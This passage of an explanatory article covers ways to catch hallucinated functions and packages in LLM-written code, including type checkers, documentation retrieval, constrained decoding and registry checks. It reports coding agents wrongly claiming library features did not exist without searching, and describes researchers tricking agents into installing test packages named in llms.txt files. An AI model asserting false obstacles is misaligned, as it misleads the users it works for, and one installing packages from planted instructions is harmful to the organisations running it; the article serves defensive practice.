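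*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a similar check for Android programs. It builds its index from the official specification and adds the methods each class inherits. The index leaves out internal methods that developers aren't supposed to call, whereas `hasattr` would find them.

Programmers can also use an ordinary type checker, such as Mypy or Pyright. These tools compare a program's calls with type stubs, which are files that list each function's parameters and its input and output types. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 200 hallucinations from each of three collections of programming tasks to see whether the tools had flagged the right problem and what a better tool could catch. The figures are percentages of each sample.

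| Task collection | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Possible for a static tool to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

When a program contained a hallucination, the tools often flagged it for a different problem, so the study's overall detection rates of 14% to 85% overstate how well they find the actual mistake. Many of the misses involved values whose type changes as the program runs. In pandas, for example, averaging one column and averaging two can produce different types of object. More than a third of the hallucinations in the ODEX and BigCodeBench samples came from unclear task descriptions, which no analysis of the code could reveal.

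Someone who only wants to know whether a name exists can probably expect better results than the table suggests. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also counted data of the wrong type as a hallucination, and Mypy did best on missing modules and failed imports.

Pyright also raises false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs it flagged in BigCodeBench contained an error. Even so, it caught more of the errors in GPT-4's programs than o3-mini did when the researchers asked o3-mini whether the code would run. In DS-1000, for instance, Pyright caught 62% of the errors and o3-mini caught 43%.

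### Giving the model the documentation

Tools can also look up documentation before the model gives its final answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the model first wrote a trial call. A keyword search for the name in that call then retrieved documentation for similar functions, and the model tried again with the results in its prompt.

The list of arguments was the most useful part of the documentation. When the search always found the right page, giving StarCoder2-3B only a function's name and arguments raised its rate of valid calls to 87%. The full documentation raised it to 89% but used 13 times as much text. A programmer who pastes documentation into a prompt should therefore include the line that lists the arguments.

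A real search sometimes finds the wrong page. Jain and colleagues simulated this with a search that returned one page, which was the right one half the time. They also tested an index lookup, which fetches documentation only if the name in the trial call is missing from a list of real functions. The table shows the percentage of StarCoder2-3B's calls that were valid.

| Method | Common functions | Rare functions |
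|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84.39 | 11.61 |
| Always fetch documentation | 67.32 | 46.07 |
| Fetch only if the name is missing from the index | 85.37 | 35.96 |

Always fetching documentation quadrupled the success rate for rare functions, even though half of the pages were wrong. For common functions, wrong pages made the model's results worse because it already knew the answer, and the search had to be right more than 80% of the time for the model to do as well as it did without documentation.

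The index lookup removed that harm but also reduced the benefit for rare functions. If the trial call uses a real function that does something else, or the right function with the wrong arguments, the name is in the index, so the model gets no help.

Jain and colleagues therefore fetched documentation when a function was missing from the index or when their confidence score was low. The index lookup catches names that the model invents with confidence, and the score can catch real functions that it chose by guessing. With this method, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones. Its rate of valid calls to rare functions rose from 39% to 55%, compared with 48% when it always received documentation, and its rate for common functions stayed at 94%.

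That still leaves 45% of the rare calls invalid, but the search in this experiment was deliberately poor. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) built a proper search for web services, which ranked the right endpoint first for 76% of tasks and among the top five for 95%. The researchers specified which service to search, which someone looking for an unfamiliar library can't always do.

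Retrieval roughly doubled the average success rate of the open models in that study, to 22%, and cut invented endpoints by 82%. But it also introduced a new kind of mistake, in which models used parameters from the documentation that the task didn't need. Asana, for example, has an optional parameter called `opt_pretty` that makes responses easier to read when debugging. It appeared on every page the search returned for Asana, and models often added it to their requests.

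Models can also fail to use the documentation they are given. Ashik and colleagues found that structured documentation improved results more than a larger model or a prompt to reason did, but models sometimes still used the version of a function learned in training when the prompt described the new one.

### Blocking invented names as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing an invalid name at all. Before the model picks each token, a program checks which tokens could still lead to valid code and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to one again:

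$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}$$

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it isn't. As a made-up example, suppose a model has written `numpy.linalg.` and gives a probability of 0.35 to `lu`, which isn't in that module, 0.20 to `qr`, 0.15 to `solve`, 0.10 in total to other real functions and 0.20 to other invented ones. The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.45, so the probability of `qr` rises to 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, and that of `solve` to 33%.

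The model can no longer write `numpy.linalg.lu`, but it also gets no indication that NumPy has no LU function. It has to write a real name, such as `qr`, which computes a different factorization. The code may then run and return the wrong matrices, where the invented name would have caused an error.

Maninger and colleagues tested the method on web services, using rules generated automatically from each service's specification. The rules eliminated invented endpoints and parameters for every model. Code Llama 70B's success rate rose from 30% to 50%, so half of its requests were still wrong even though they used only real endpoints and parameters. Combining the rules with retrieval gave the best result, a 67% success rate for DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

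The method requires control over the model's token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use it with GPT-4o. Their prototype also slowed the model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, though they cite other implementations that add almost no delay.

Constrained decoding worked less well for Python libraries. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built their rules from docstrings, the descriptions developers write in a library's code. On ODEX, the rules reduced Qwen3 8B's answers with invented features from 6.0% to 4.4%, but also reduced its correct answers from 33.2% to 28.3%. Results for the other models and tasks were mixed.

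Python docstrings are often incomplete, while a web service's specification is supposed to list every parameter. The rules also cover only calls that include the library's name or its usual abbreviation. If a program imports the class `CountVectorizer` by name and calls it with an invented parameter, the rules don't catch the error.

### Real functions that do the wrong job

A function that passes every check so far can still be the wrong one. Suppose a model recommends `numpy.linalg.cholesky` for factoring this matrix:

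```python
A = numpy.array([[2.0, 1.0],
                 [0.0, 3.0]])
L = numpy.linalg.cholesky(A)
print(L @ L.T)
```

The function exists and the call is valid. Python raises no error, because `cholesky` assumes that the matrix is symmetric and reads only its diagonal and lower half. But multiplying the factors gives a matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the 1 above the diagonal of `A` is lost. The programmer can catch this by comparing the product with `A`, or by reading in the documentation that the function is only for certain matrices.

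Mistakes like this may be more common than invented names. *CodeTD* (2026) reports that about 78% of the incorrect code from modern models contains a logical error, meaning that it doesn't do what the prompt asked. Getting a program to run does little to correct such errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair GPT-4's faulty DS-1000 programs using Pyright's reports. The share of all GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 77% to 82%, but the share that were correct rose only from 48% to 49%.

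### Packages that exist but are not the right one

PyPI, the Python package registry, returns a "not found" error if it has no project with a given name, and information about the project if it does. The error means that `pip install` can't currently get a package of that name from PyPI. An import statement using the name may still be correct, because modules such as `json` come with Python itself and others are installed under a different name from the one used to import them.

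A registered name proves even less. Raj and Sahu combined a PyPI lookup with a second program that judged whether a registered package looked suspicious. The combination flagged 179 package names in the output of two Llama models, counting repeats. Half of those names didn't exist on PyPI, and the other 90 flags were for registered packages. Some of the names closely resemble those of well-known projects:

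| Name flagged | Package the programmer probably wants | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | `Pillow` | 36 |
| `faiss` | `faiss-cpu` or `faiss-gpu` | 10 |
| `tabula` | `tabula-py` | 4 |
| `haystack` | `haystack-ai` | 2 |
| `camelot` | `camelot-py` | 1 |
| `skimage` | `scikit-image` | 1 |

Raj and Sahu describe the registered half as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes, and conclude that a registry check alone would miss half the hallucinations. But the six names in the table account for 54 of the 90 flags, and each is the correct import name for the package in the middle column (apart from the capitalization of `PIL`). Since the detector took most names from import statements, many of the flags were probably for correct code.

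A program with the correct line `import tabula` fails if `tabula-py` isn't installed, with an error that gives only the module name, `tabula`. Someone who then runs `pip install tabula` gets a different package. A registry check wouldn't catch the mistake, because a package named `tabula` exists.

Raj and Sahu's detector uses a table to match 24 known import names to their install names, such as `cv2` to `opencv-python`. It consults the table only if PyPI has no package under the import name. If it checked the table first, an attacker who registered `cv2` on PyPI could have a malicious package approved because the name was in the table. A person can avoid the problem by taking the install command from the project's website or code repository.

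Raj and Sahu did not inspect each registered package, so it is less certain whether the packages are suspicious. Their second program relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the project linked to GitHub. PyPI usually doesn't reveal the number of maintainers, and an attacker can add a link, so the program can flag a small legitimate project and miss a well-disguised malicious one. It would also tend to flag any new package. A project's first release date and GitHub history are better clues, but they aren't conclusive.

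### Documentation that names an unclaimed package

Even genuine documentation can name a package that nobody has registered. Many websites now publish an `llms.txt` file, which summarises the site for AI agents and links to its most useful pages. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files.

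According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers at an Israeli startup searched the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. They found 8,265 such files, of which 120, or about 1.5%, referred to unregistered packages or web domains. The researchers registered a few of the names and published test packages that contacted their server when run.

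The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that a computer at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and that dozens of other organisations followed. It says that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all followed the faulty instructions. The article calls the problem slopsquatting, but the names came from company websites, as a result of abandoned packages, renamed projects and copying errors. An agent with perfect retrieval would have found the same wrong instructions. An official page is therefore good evidence of which package a project means, but the programmer still has to check that the project controls that name on the registry.

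### What coding agents look up

Coding agents can run all of these checks themselves, but they don't always. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how agents without internet access searched libraries installed on their machine. When the prompt gave little guidance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never looked at the library in 24% of tasks, and in another 24% it only listed the files or printed the version.

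The agent skipped checking only well-known libraries, including pandas in 76% of the tasks that used it. This is a sensible way to save time because models remember common functions well. With more detailed instructions, the agent almost never skipped checking pandas, and the share of tasks in which it read documentation or examples before writing code rose from 13% to 100%.

When agents did search, they mostly checked names they already had in mind. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, such as `RevoluteJointBuilder`, and no more than 20% shared a word with the task. Searching this way works well for catching invented names but poorly for finding functions whose names the model doesn't know. The agents often wrote code for things the library could already do.

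Agents also wrongly denied that features existed when the library was available to them. They often said a library lacked a feature, but in a sample of 150 tasks, they had searched for the feature first in only 22% to 38% of these cases. In one task, the agent needed to reduce words to their stems with tantivy, a text-search library for Rust. It searched for the right word but kept only the first 100 lines of results, which left out the relevant part. It concluded that tantivy had no stemming and scored zero. In all six attempts with more reasoning, the agent used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96 out of 100.

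In everyday work, coding agents rarely open API documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions, in which agents searched, read or edited documentation 3,033 times. Only about 40 of these events (1.3%) involved an API reference. Most involved instructions written for agents or the agents' own notes. The study found no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against documentation.

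Their method covered only files in the project, so it missed websites and comments in source code. Agents may have been checking names in the libraries themselves, as they did in Orlanski and colleagues' study, where reading source code was common.

Neither study counted how many invented names remained in the finished code. The closest figures are Fan and colleagues' hallucination rates of 16% and 29% for models that could search the web but could not test against installed libraries. An agent that runs its code should leave fewer such errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many remain.

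### An order for questions and checks

A programmer can start with the model's suggestion and stop as soon as a check rules it out:

1. **Ask which function does the job before asking for code.** Describe the task, state the library's version and ask for more than one candidate. Treat the names as search terms.
2. **If the library is already installed, test the name there.** Import the exact module, then use `hasattr` and `inspect.signature` in the project's own environment. In Rust or Java, compile a small program that makes the call.
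3. **If the name is missing, search the documentation by task.** The function may have moved, changed its name or arrived in a later version. NumPy's page on linear algebra, for example, sends readers to SciPy for LU decomposition. Do the same if the model says that no such function exists, especially for a large library.
4. **If the name exists, read its description and try a case with a known answer.** For `scipy.linalg.lu`, multiply the three matrices it returns and compare the product with the original. For a web service, use a test account.
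5. **If the function needs a new package, find the project before installing anything.** Take the install name from the project's own site, then check that the registry page links to the same code repository and that the repository's instructions use the same name. Don't guess the install name from an import error.
6. **If an agent does the work, make it show the check.** Ask for the command it ran and the output, and require approval before it installs a package that the project doesn't already use.

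For a familiar function in an installed library, running the code usually covers steps 2 and 4. The extra steps are worth the time when the library is obscure, the function is new or the answer ends in an install command.
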